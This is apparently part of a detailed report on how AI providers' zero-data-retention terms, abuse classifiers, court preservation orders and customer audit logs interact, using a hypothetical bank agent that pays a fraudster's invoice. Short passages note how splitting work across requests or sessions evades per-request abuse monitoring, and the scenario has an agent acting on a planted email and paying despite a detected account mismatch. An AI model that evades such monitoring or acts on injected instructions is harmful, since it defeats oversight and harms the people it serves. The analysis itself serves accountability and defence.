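An exemption from abuse logging does not always stop other kinds of storage. OpenAI's Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customer text out of the abuse logs, but features can still save it. For instance, the Responses API, OpenAI's interface for multi-step work, saves responses for at least 30 days by default. OpenAI's other exemption, zero data retention (ZDR), also turns off that saving. A developer can turn it off for a single request by setting `store` to false, but AWS and Google warn that this is not enough for ZDR on their platforms, because the host may still keep a copy for safety purposes.

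Agents are especially likely to use features outside ZDR because many of these features are built for long tasks. If the bank's agent used Google's Deep Research agent to look into a new supplier, Google would keep the prompts and search results for seven days unless the bank deleted the session sooner. If it used Google Maps to check the supplier's address, Google would keep the prompt and the answer for 30 days, and the bank could not turn this off. Newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool fall outside ZDR by default because they filter results by running code, and code execution stores data for up to 30 days. Upgrading the search tool could therefore end ZDR for part of the agent's work without any change to the contract.

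AWS has the best protection against this sort of mistake. A customer can set Bedrock's retention mode to "none", and AWS then rejects any request to a model that requires storage. An administrator can also stop colleagues from changing the setting. The setting applies to one region at a time, so a customer has to configure it separately in each region it uses.

### How retain-on-flag works

Google's abuse monitoring of its ordinary models largely follows the retain-on-flag approach. Automated classifiers check requests, and if they detect suspicious activity that needs further investigation, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days. Authorised employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them. If the customer does not fix the problem, or the abuse is severe or repeated, Google may suspend the customer's access. Google Cloud may use the logged prompts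 only to decide whether the customer broke its rules. It does not encrypt them with customer-managed keys, so a customer cannot block Google's access to them by withdrawing its key.

The 90-day limit replaced a 30-day limit that appeared in a September 2025 version of Google Cloud's page. By day 45, a flagged prompt from the day of the bank's false payment would have been gone under the old limit but could still exist under the new one.

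For these models, Google's terms mention logging prompts but not replies, although its terms for some other models mention both. An agent's tool calls are part of the model's replies, so the log could omit the most important line. Suppose a classifier flagged the request just before call 140. Google's log would then contain the fraudster's invoice but perhaps not the model's instruction to pay it. The bank's software sends the whole record back each time, so the instruction would appear in the next request, but Google would log that request only if it was flagged too.

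Providers also differ in how quickly a flag leads to a person reading the text. At Microsoft, software, including language models, normally reviews suspicious traffic first without storing the text. If human review is needed, an authorised employee retrieves individual requests by ID from a secured workstation after a manager approves the access. For Azure models deployed in the European Economic Area, the employee must also be located there. On Bedrock, flagged traffic for OpenAI models goes to further automated analysis, and AWS promises that its staff will not review content unless the model's provider requires it. A false alarm is less intrusive on Bedrock than at Google, where it can lead to an employee reading a company's prompt.

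OpenAI retains a narrow category of flagged content even for ZDR customers. It scans incoming images and files, including images that an agent submits while operating a computer, and keeps an image for manual review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI says it makes this exception because the law requires it to report apparent material of this kind. AWS has a similar exception for images sent to or produced by models on Bedrock. It may block the request, store and review the image, and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US body that receives such reports.

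Anthropic's exception is broader because it covers text and any violation of its usage policy. If its systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even if the customer has ZDR. Its general terms for business customers also let it keep the classifier scores of flagged chats for up to seven years. Anthropic could therefore have a chat's score for as long as five years without the text needed to check whether the classifier was right.

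### How many of the flagged requests are harmful

When misuse is rare, a log of flagged traffic consists almost entirely of harmless requests. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests, a figure called its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, its false-positive rate. The numbers are invented, since the providers' terms do not give error rates. The classifier would flag:

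- 0.9 × 10 = 9 harmful requests
- 0.001 × 9,999,990 ≈ 10,000 harmless requests

The provider therefore keeps about 10,009 requests, of which 9 (roughly one in 1,100) are harmful. It discards the one remaining harmful request along with nearly 10 million harmless ones.

The share of harmful requests in the log depends heavily on how common misuse is and on the false-positive rate:

| Harmful requests in 10 million | False-positive rate | Requests kept | Harmful requests kept | Harmful share of the log |
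|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 10,009 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 18,990 | 9,000 | 47% |

Even in the first row, keeping only flagged requests is much better for privacy than storing everything. If 10 million requests were one day's traffic, a 30-day log of everything would hold 300 million requests, while a 90-day log of flagged requests would hold about 900,000. A provider could reasonably accept thousands of false alarms to catch nine attempts to build a weapon, but that many would be harder to justify for minor breaches of a usage policy.

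At one minute per request, a single reviewer would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to read all 10,009 flagged requests and find the nine real cases of abuse. A second automated check could remove most of the false alarms first, which may be one reason Microsoft uses one. Customers with an exemption get no human review, and Microsoft warns that its detection of abuse "may be less accurate" without it.

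The calculation counts requests, but an agent makes many requests in one task. If each harmless request had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, a 200-call task would have a 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, chance of at least one flag. A single flag near the end could cause most of the task to be stored, because the flagged request contains the record of the earlier steps. But the flags would not be independent. An agent sends the same text repeatedly, so an email that is wrongly flagged once may be flagged dozens of times, while most other tasks pass without a flag. False alarms would also be concentrated among certain customers. A security company that uses agents to analyse malware would probably have far more of its work stored than a bank that uses them to pay for stationery.

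A customer may have to answer these false alarms without the provider's records. AWS emails the address on the account to ask about suspected violations and may suspend a customer that does not respond. Microsoft likewise tells customers exempt from human review to be ready to respond to a notification. If the provider has deleted the text, only the customer's own log can show that the request was innocent, so a company that buys ZDR and keeps no log would struggle to contest a classifier's mistake.

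### Whether "zero" is an accurate name

Providers disagree about whether a service that keeps flagged traffic counts as ZDR. On Bedrock, the default for most OpenAI models is to keep only flagged traffic, and AWS tells customers who want nothing kept to ask for "full ZDR". Anthropic may keep flagged traffic even under ZDR. A customer could therefore have ZDR contracts with both companies, but only Anthropic's would allow flagged traffic to be kept.

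The name "zero data retention" is most accurate when the exception is small and the customer can tell in advance what will trigger it. OpenAI's exception for images nearly meets both conditions. A bank that sends only text will never trigger it, and a bank that sends scanned invoices has little reason to worry about it. Anthropic's exception is harder to predict. It covers storage needed to "combat misuse" ("misuse or harm" in newer wording), and customers cannot inspect the automated system that does the flagging.

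In Anthropic's favour, the exception is public, and most customers may rarely meet it if the false-positive rate is low. At the hypothetical rate of 0.1%, nearly a fifth of harmless 200-call tasks could contain something Anthropic may keep. At one in a million, about one task in 5,000 could, and few people would object to calling that zero retention. Unless Anthropic tells customers how often it flags their traffic, they cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth, and "no retention unless flagged" would be a more accurate name.

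Google may log all prompts and responses for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version of its newest model, for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment. Its software analyses the logs for patterns of use, partly by breaking the text into anonymised fragments. For customers with a Master Agreement, Google calls this "ZDR-aligned" because the text stays in the customer's environment and Google has no right to have people review it. These protections limit where the text is kept and who reads it, but the text is still stored, and the customer does not hold the encryption key. The arrangement would therefore not satisfy a company policy that forbids any storage.

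### What a late flag cannot recover

Retain-on-flag would have a second limitation even if the classifier judged every individual request correctly. An agent's early steps can look harmless until a later step reveals their purpose, and by then the provider may have discarded them. OpenAI acknowledges that it currently checks each interaction separately for ZDR customers. It has been developing Private Safety Processing to compare related requests without giving its staff access to the text.

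How much the provider keeps after a late flag depends on how the agent works. If the software sends the full record with each call, as the bank's does, a flag at call 150 would also capture call 140. But a long task can outgrow the text a model can read at once, so the software deletes old tool results or replaces earlier steps with a summary. Anthropic offers features for both. If the fraudster's email arrived at call 30 and a summary had replaced it by call 150, the flagged request might contain only the fact that the supplier had new bank details. The provider would also miss anything the agent did in a separate session or handed to a second agent that kept its own record. An attacker who knows this can split the work so that no single request contains much of it.

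One remedy is to start storing a customer's traffic after a serious flag, which is roughly how OpenAI's Safety Retention works. If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can make particular models ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer after notifying them in writing. It may then keep what its classifiers flag on those models, but nothing else changes. Microsoft has a softer version. If its software finds signs of severe or recurring abuse by an exempt customer, Microsoft may ask the customer to agree to human review, and agreeing reduces the customer's risk of suspension.

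This preserves the promise for all other customers, and the flagged customer knows when its own terms change. However, it cannot recover the steps that led to the first flag. The notice is useful if the customer is a victim, for example if someone has hijacked the bank's agent, because the bank can investigate from its own side. If the customer is the abuser, the notice gives it time to leave or to behave well for a while. OpenAI's version would also miss anything the classifier failed to flag, and a large company could lose part of its ZDR protection because of one employee's actions.

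The other remedy is a short rolling buffer. The provider would hold all traffic for a few hours, then delete it unless a flag arrived first. The bank's agent made 200 calls over three days, or about 2.8 an hour if they were evenly spaced. At that rate, a flag on the last call would come nearly 22 hours after the false payment at call 140. A one-hour buffer would already have deleted that call, while a 24-hour buffer would still hold it. Neither would help with a fraud that no classifier flagged.

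Some existing contracts already allow something similar. With Google's ZDR, a customer can leave in-memory caching on, which holds inputs and outputs for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. But Google Cloud promises to use this data only for speed, so a customer who accepts the cache has not agreed to a safety archive. Anthropic is stricter in one respect. One of its features holds a conversation in encrypted memory, never writes it to disk, and deletes it within an hour of its last use, but Anthropic still treats the feature as ineligible for ZDR.

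A buffer would weaken the zero-retention promise more than storing only flagged traffic does, because it would apply to every customer all the time. The provider could no longer claim to hold nothing after returning a reply. An intruder could read the last day's traffic, and a court could order the provider to stop deleting it.

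## The New York Times order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats

In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI copied millions of Times articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them for users. Other publishers also sued, and one federal court in New York is handling the cases together. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which contain users' prompts and the replies, to find out how often it had reproduced their articles. OpenAI had kept tens of billions of these chats, but it deleted the ones that users chose not to keep.

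In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages the exchange of evidence in the case, to make OpenAI keep everything. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats due for deletion, and wanted to hear "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". By May she still had no answer, and the publishers had written to her again with figures suggesting that OpenAI was deleting a large amount of data. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

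Three days later, Wang declined to reconsider in her second *Order* (2025). She repeated a hypothetical from the January hearing, in which a user gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. If such users deleted more of their chats than others did, a sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying.

OpenAI (2025) objected that nobody had produced evidence of users deleting chats to hide evidence. It also argued that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. Even so, the remaining 0.006% of 10 billion chats would be 600,000 chats. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats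 because they were infringing copyright.

### Which services the order covered

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the services affected:

| Service | Covered | What OpenAI normally stored |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes | Chats, until up to 30 days after the user deleted them |
| API without ZDR | Yes | Prompts and replies in its logs, up to 30 days |
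| API endpoints under a ZDR agreement | No | No prompts or replies |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | Chats, for as long as the customer's administrators chose |

The order applied to logs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted. It contained no exemption for ZDR customers, who were protected because OpenAI had no logs of their prompts and replies, not because of its promise to them. OpenAI had also promised ordinary API customers a 30-day limit on retention, which did not protect them. Wang acknowledged that OpenAI might have contractual obligations to its users, but she kept the order in force.

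The order could therefore still have affected a ZDR customer that used a feature outside ZDR, such as saved conversations. If a provider keeps flagged traffic even under ZDR, a similar order could cover that traffic too.

ChatGPT Enterprise was excluded for a different reason, since OpenAI does store those chats. OpenAI reports that Wang clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order did not cover them. According to the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI maintains that it does not have "possession, custody, or control" of Enterprise logs. That is the legal test for whether a party has to produce a document.

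OpenAI made a related argument that API customers generally direct the retention of their own records. It said these customers could not choose individual logs to delete, so Wang's concern about users hiding their tracks did not apply to them. This was probably OpenAI's best argument, but Wang kept the API logs in the order. The publishers did have a point, because automatic deletion left them with no API logs older than 30 days, whether or not any customer had something to hide.

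### How the duty ended

Wang told OpenAI at the May hearing that the order was "not forever" (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case*, 2025). OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025.

In October 2025, after its duty under the order had ended, OpenAI wrote that it was still storing some user data from April to September because the publishers continued to demand it. The period begins before the order, presumably because OpenAI still had the previous 30 days' data when the order arrived. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It lets only a small, audited legal and security team access the stored data, and only to meet legal obligations.

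### The dispute over 20 million chats

OpenAI later had to hand over a sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample left out deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise logs. The publishers had asked for 120 million chats and accepted OpenAI's smaller figure as a first step.

OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample. It offered to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. In a letter to her, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's concern for privacy a pretext for withholding evidence. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale could not be reconciled with the rule that discovery must be proportionate. (Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side has to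 give the other relevant evidence.)

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards for users that Wang relied on. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of chats, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the publishers could use the material. Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretaps, but Stein considered ChatGPT users' privacy interest weaker than the one in that case, because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. The same reasoning could apply to an agent's prompts in a provider's abuse log.

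OpenAI had already delivered a first version in December 2025, in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per chat and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. According to the publishers, even that version hid some of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search.

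In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that these dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied text. They came from two existing sets, of 78 million and 10 million. Wang postponed deciding whether to penalise OpenAI.

The publishers filed a new motion for sanctions in July. They allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs for their articles when it had already done so. They also allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and had to replace over a million chats in the sample as a result. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), OpenAI responded that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case. The court does not appear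 to have ruled on the motion. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the parties were also waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial.

### How a safety log becomes evidence in somebody else's case

A copyright dispute forced OpenAI to indefinitely keep API abuse logs it normally deleted after 30 days, although its API customers had no part in the dispute. OpenAI pointed out that legal research services built on its API rely on its retention policies when they deal with their own clients. At least one outsider tried to join the case to object, but Wang denied the request on procedural grounds.

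Suppose the bank had been running its invoice agent on the ordinary API, the false payment had gone out on 1 June 2025, and the bank had noticed on 16 July. OpenAI would normally have deleted the request for call 140 by the start of July, but the order would have required OpenAI to keep it. That would have put the bank's invoices at more risk, and the bank probably could not have used the request to investigate the payment, because OpenAI had locked the data away for legal purposes.

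With ZDR, OpenAI would have had no copy to preserve or produce under a subpoena, and none that a thief could steal. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the order a "massive competitive disadvantage" for OpenAI because paying API customers might switch to a provider that could keep its promises about deletion. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data.

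ZDR may not be a complete defence against a court order. The order required OpenAI only to stop deleting data, but a court can also require a company to start recording it. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to start keeping server data that had previously passed only through memory. Such an order would affect future traffic but could not recover data a provider had already discarded.

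Discovery is also expensive. The publishers count at least 14 motions and 11 hearings in their dispute with OpenAI over evidence, and OpenAI says it has spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars. A dispute over one agent's 200 calls would cost far less, but the log could be more damaging. If the agent recorded that the account number did not match the register and then paid anyway, the supplier's lawyers would probably read that line to the court. The bank's own lawyers might well prefer a short retention period, then, even if its security team wanted a long one.

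### Why litigants need the logs

The publishers respond that only OpenAI's logs can show what ChatGPT produced for its users. Without the logs, they have to rely on experiments, which OpenAI dismissed as the work of paid experts manipulating its services. The bank's unpaid supplier would be in a similar position, because it never saw the agent's instructions or the approval screen and could not recreate them.

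If companies could escape liability by keeping no records, those with the most to hide would have the strongest incentive to keep none. A company that uses ZDR for ordinary confidentiality reasons has done nothing wrong, but it leaves an injured party with as little evidence as a company that uses ZDR to hide misconduct.

Logs can also help the company that keeps them. OpenAI argued that a representative sample of its stored chats would show that people do not use ChatGPT to read news articles. Wang found that even chats containing none of the publishers' material could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. According to the publishers, OpenAI also searched its API logs soon after the Times sued for the examples of copied text in the complaint.

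Without a log, the bank would struggle to defend itself. The payment system would still show that the money went to the wrong account, which is most of the supplier's case. But the bank would have no evidence that its agent had checked the register or that an employee had approved the payment after seeing the correct details. Deleting records therefore makes more sense for the model provider, which is seldom a party to its customers' disputes, than for the bank, which would probably be the defendant.

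### When a customer has to preserve its own logs

The May 2025 order bound OpenAI and did not require its customers to keep anything. A customer's duty to preserve evidence arises from its own disputes. Under the US case law that the News Plaintiffs cite, the duty begins when a party has notice that evidence is relevant to litigation, or should have known that it may be relevant to future litigation. The party must then suspend routine deletion, which lawyers call a litigation hold. Its preservation steps must be reasonable and proportionate. English courts impose a similar duty once a party contemplates litigation.

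For the bank, the outcome would depend on when its log expired:

- If the bank deleted its agent logs automatically after 30 days, a US court would not normally punish it for losing call 140, unless it had reason to expect a dispute before then. A complaint from the supplier on day 20 might have been enough.
- If the bank kept its logs for 60 days, it would have to switch off deletion on day 45. If it forgot and the supplier suffered as a result, a court could order measures to make up for the harm, such as barring the bank from relying on the records that remained.
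- If the bank deleted the log on purpose to deprive the supplier of it, the court could presume that the log was unfavourable to the bank, or instruct the jury to presume so.

Besides the agent's log, the bank would need to keep the fraudster's email, the history of changes to the supplier register and the approval record. If an outside monitoring company held the agent's traces, the bank would probably have to preserve those too, because US courts generally treat data as under a party's control if the party has a legal right to obtain it. A provider's abuse log is a harder case, since the customer often has no way to retrieve it.

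A duty to preserve generally applies to records that exist, so the bank could probably keep its ZDR contract during the dispute. Turning off its own logging after the supplier complained would be much harder to justify.

An early, narrow agreement could spare both sides a blanket order. The law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) says these rulings give companies an opportunity to propose proportionate discovery terms that protect privacy. OpenAI first told the Times about its deletion practices in February 2024, but 15 months later the two sides still had not agreed on a sample, and Wang ordered OpenAI to keep everything. The bank could offer to preserve the logs of the three-day run that contained the false payment, along with the related emails and approvals, and continue deleting the logs of its other runs on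 schedule.

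## Salesforce's audit trail and other logs kept by the customer

The bank can preserve the logs of its three-day run only if it created them, and many companies leave logging to a software vendor. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, is a well-documented example. Its Agentforce product lets companies build agents that work with those records. Salesforce has zero-retention agreements with outside model providers such as OpenAI, according to Salesforce's *Trust Layer*. Salesforce can also save the prompts and replies covered by those agreements, along with the agent's actions, to a database in the customer's own Salesforce account.

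### The path of a request through Agentforce

If the bank builds its invoice agent on Agentforce, it has to turn the logging on itself, because Salesforce asks customers to opt in before it stores this data. The audit trail also uses up credits the customer has paid for, according to Tableau, a Salesforce company. A bank that never turned the logging on, or turned it off to save credits, would have ZDR at the model provider and no audit trail of its own.

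When an invoice arrives, Agentforce builds a prompt from the bank's records, using only data that the user running the agent is allowed to see. Some Salesforce products then mask the prompt, replacing names and other sensitive details with placeholders before it leaves Salesforce. Salesforce turned masking off for Agentforce, although *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* describes Agentforce as masking prompts. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* explains that masking slowed agents down and hid details they needed, and its training page *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer* confirms that masking is "currently disabled for agents". The model provider would therefore receive the supplier's name and full account number, and the bank would depend on the ZDR agreement to stop the provider keeping them.

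The prompt then passes through a gateway to the model. OpenAI would normally keep the text for a while to check for abuse, but Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey* says that OpenAI agreed to store nothing and that Salesforce took over the moderation. Salesforce scores text from 0 to 1 for toxic language, in categories such as violence, hate and profanity. This scoring would not have caught the false payment, because an instruction to pay a fraudster can be polite.

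Agentforce can record both the calls to the model and the steps the agent takes. For each model call, it stores the full prompt, any masked version, the model, its provider, the user and the time, according to Salesforce's *Gen Ai Gateway Request DMO*. A matching record holds the reply. For each agent step, whether a model call or an action, Salesforce's *AI Agent Interaction Step DMO* lists fields for the input, the output, any error, the start and end times, and the values of relevant variables before and after the step. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that these session traces also include the agent's reasoning steps.

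An investigator could therefore see exactly what the agent passed to the payment action at call 140 and trace back through the earlier steps to find where the false account number first appeared. Salesforce's *New skill* (2026) describes a tool that assembles one session's records into a tree for this kind of work.

The bank controls who can read these records. *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud* (Bhonsle, 2024), by a Salesforce engineer, gives a short database query that retrieves prompts, replies and feedback across every application. The query helps investigators, but an analyst with the same access could also read what employees had asked a human-resources agent, so the bank would want to restrict access to the tables before filling them.

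The bank also decides how long the data stays in its database. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* says that Salesforce keeps audit and feedback data for 30 days for compliance, but doesn't make clear whether this is a separate copy. Thirty days would again be too short for the invoice fraud. The bank could send its traces to an outside monitoring system, but according to Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)*, it could export only sessions that began within the previous 72 hours. If the invoice agent's three-day run were a single session, it would reach that limit just as it finished.

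### Which compliance records contain the text

Microsoft splits its record of each use of Copilot, its AI assistant, into two parts. One is an audit log in Microsoft's Purview compliance software, which records the user, the time, the files Copilot read, the agent's version and the model. It also marks files in which Microsoft detected hidden instructions to the AI. The log contains message IDs but no prompts or replies, and Microsoft keeps it for 180 days by default.

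Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses* says that for most Copilot products, the text of prompts and responses goes into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where the customer's retention policy applies. According to Microsoft, a litigation hold on the mailbox suspends permanent deletion. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* conflicts with this, claiming that Microsoft discards Copilot conversations once a session ends.

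In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, administrators can set the retention period for the text to zero days or turn off audit logging. Microsoft also excludes some channels from the log. On day 45 the bank could therefore have an audit entry with the ID of a transcript that no longer existed. *Control 1.7 — Troubleshooting*, a practitioner's guide for financial firms, lists a similar failure scenario, in which an auditor wants the prompts and replies but the firm has only metadata.

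OpenAI and Anthropic offer compliance interfaces that let a customer's software retrieve records from the provider. The available records depend mostly on whether the customer bought a finished chat product or builds its own agents on the API.

| Record | Text of prompts and replies | What else it records |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce audit trail and session traces | Yes, if the customer turns them on | Agent steps, safety scores, user feedback |
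| Microsoft Purview audit log | No | Users, times, files read, message IDs, changes to agents |
| Microsoft mailbox copy | Yes, subject to the customer's retention policy | Little beyond the conversation |
| OpenAI Compliance API for ChatGPT Enterprise | Yes | Uploaded files, users, workspace data |
| OpenAI audit log for API organisations | No | Logins, new keys, changes to projects and permissions |
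| Anthropic Compliance API for Claude Enterprise | Yes | Files, logins, administrative changes |
| Anthropic Compliance API for its developer platform | No | Administrative changes and actions on stored files and other resources |

The interfaces for ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise can return conversations because the provider stores them. A bank that calls the API under ZDR gets only administrative events. These might show that somebody created a new key the day before the false payment, but not what the agent did with that key. Some buyers probably see "audit log" in a list of features and assume it covers their agents' actions.

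### When the bank holds the only evidence

Suppose the supplier, Harrow Paper, says the bank's negligence caused the false payment. The bank chose what to log and how long to keep it, and it now chooses which entries to show. Under ZDR, the model provider has no copy of the text to compare them with.

The published fields for an Agentforce step include the ID of the previous step, which shows the order of events. They do not include a fingerprint or signature, so Harrow Paper could not tell from the records alone whether someone had changed the text of a step. Salesforce runs the database and might be able to confirm that the text is unchanged, but it is the bank's supplier and has no obligation to Harrow Paper.

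A hash chain is the usual way to make later edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. In a chain, the fingerprint of each entry depends on the entry itself and on the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint *n* = H(fingerprint *n* − 1, entry *n*)

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to calculate by hand, but a toy version shows the principle. It reduces each entry to the last four digits of its account number, adds three times the previous fingerprint, and keeps the last four digits of the total. Suppose the fraudster's invoice gave an account ending 9035, the supplier register still listed the real one, ending 2208, and the agent paid 9035 anyway. A bank employee later changes the register entry in the log to 9035, so that the agent appears to have checked the number and found a match.

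| Tool call | Original account | Original fingerprint | Account after the edit | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137, read email | 9035 | 9035 | 9035 | 9035 |
| 138, look up supplier | 2208 | 9313 | 9035 | 6140 |
| 139, request approval | 9035 | 6974 | 9035 | 7455 |
| 140, send payment | 9035 | 9957 | 9035 | 1400 |

For call 138, the original calculation is 3 × 9035 + 2208 = 29,313, which gives 9313. If the employee changes only the account number, the stored fingerprint no longer matches the entry. If he also recalculates every fingerprint from there on, the chain is consistent again, but it ends in 1400 instead of 9957. Anyone outside the bank who had a copy of 9957 would know that something had changed. Without such a copy, Harrow Paper would see a chain that passed every check. (With this toy function, the employee could also find another set of edits that ended in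 9957. SHA-256 makes that practically impossible.)

Now suppose the agent's software never logged the register lookup. The chain would have three entries, with the fingerprints 9035, 6140 and 7455, and it would still be valid. Numbering the entries would reveal if somebody deleted one later, but it would not reveal this omission, because the software would give the next number to the approval request.

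Such gaps can be accidental. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* mentions that Microsoft had to fix Copilot audit records that were missing some data about the files Copilot had used. A hash chain over those records would have protected the incomplete version. The supplier register's access log might reveal a missing lookup. The model provider's billing records could also help, since a provider that keeps no text still has to count requests to charge for them.

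### Write-once storage and outside timestamps

Write-once storage prevents edits instead of exposing them. Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, has two modes. In the stricter mode, nobody in the customer's account, including the main administrator, can delete or overwrite a record before its retention date, but closing the AWS account would still destroy it. In the less strict mode, a user with a special permission can override the lock. Harrow Paper's lawyers would want to know which mode the bank had used and from what date.

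The drawback is that if the agent copies a password or an employee's medical details into the log, the bank cannot remove them until the retention period ends, so it should filter entries before storing them. A long retention period also doesn't guarantee that a record can't be altered. *Control 1.7 — Troubleshooting* describes a failure scenario in which a firm assumed that Microsoft's ten-year retention add-on satisfied the electronic storage requirements of SEC Rule 17a-4.

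An outside timestamping service supplies the independent copy of the fingerprint that a hash chain needs. The bank could send its latest fingerprint to the service every hour, and the service would sign it together with the time and return it. The service receives only the fingerprint, not the invoices. Over a three-day run, the bank would collect 72 signed fingerprints. To alter an entry undetected, an employee would have to do it before the next fingerprint was sent, at most an hour after the entry was made.

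A dishonest bank could still keep two versions of the log, have both timestamped, and later produce the more flattering one. It could not easily do this if it had to send every fingerprint to one recipient, such as its external auditor, who expected exactly one an hour.

The model provider could also help without storing any text, by signing a fingerprint of each prompt and reply and giving the bank the signature to keep. An expert working for Harrow Paper could then check that the bank had not altered the prompt or the reply. The signature would not show what the payment system did, and the bank could still withhold the exchange unless the signatures were numbered in sequence.

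### Who could demand the log

A reliable log is of little use to Harrow Paper if the bank can refuse to show it. On-demand access means the customer keeps the log but must produce part of it under certain conditions. Several parties could have a right to this access, though on different grounds.

| Who asks | Likely trigger | Basis | If the bank refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A safety check flags a request, or another investigation leads to the account | A clause in the ZDR contract | It loses ZDR for future requests, or the provider suspends its account |
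| Regulator | An inspection, complaint or reported incident | Statute | Fines, orders or limits on its business |
| Auditor | A scheduled audit or a specific incident | The audit engagement, or an audit clause in a client's contract | The auditor reports the gap or withholds certification |
| Court | A lawsuit to which the log is relevant | Rules of evidence and procedure | Sanctions, possibly including findings against the bank |

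The bank's ZDR contract makes little difference to regulators and courts, because a private agreement cannot cancel a legal duty to produce records. An auditor's rights depend on who hired it. Harrow Paper could ask for an access clause in its supply contract, but as a paper merchant it probably has little bargaining power with the bank.

Google and AWS already use a weak form of on-demand access when they ask customers to explain suspected violations. But customers can answer without producing a log, and neither company's terms require them to keep one.

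Salesforce's agreement with OpenAI goes further in that Salesforce does the moderation OpenAI gave up and tracks it in the audit trail. However, Salesforce's description of the agreement does not mention any right for OpenAI to see the results, so OpenAI seems to rely on Salesforce to act on them.

A clause that gave the provider a real right of access would have to deal with at least the following points:

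- **What the customer keeps.** The bank would have to keep a complete log for a fixed period, such as 90 days. The log would have to include the provider's ID for each request, because a provider that has deleted the text can only identify a suspicious request by its ID.
- **What triggers access.** The provider would send a written notice giving the request ID and the rule that it suspects somebody broke. Without a specific trigger, the provider could go looking through a customer's business whenever it liked.
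- **Who reads it.** The bank would send the entries for that session to a reviewer whom both sides had accepted in advance. The reviewer could tell the provider whether there was a violation without passing on the invoices.
- **How quickly.** Five working days might be reasonable for a bank with a compliance department. A serious attack would need a faster procedure.
- **What happens on refusal.** The provider could end ZDR for the customer's future requests and suspend it in severe cases. It could also sue for breach of contract, but it could not seize the log.

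Banks know such clauses mainly as the party doing the inspecting. EU rules on digital resilience in finance require a bank's contracts with its most important technology suppliers to let the bank and its regulators inspect the supplier. Software companies have long sent auditors to check whether customers have paid for enough licences, but an agent's prompts reveal far more than a count of installed programs.

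### Making access a condition of ZDR

The main argument for requiring access is that it exposes much less data than a 30-day log held by the provider. The bank hands over one session, after somebody has given a reason, and keeps the rest of its traffic. If a court ordered the provider to preserve prompts, it would have none to preserve. Ezell and colleagues suggested restricting which customers are eligible for ZDR. An access clause would be less restrictive, because any customer willing to keep a log could qualify. Every ZDR customer would also have a log it could use to contest false alarms.

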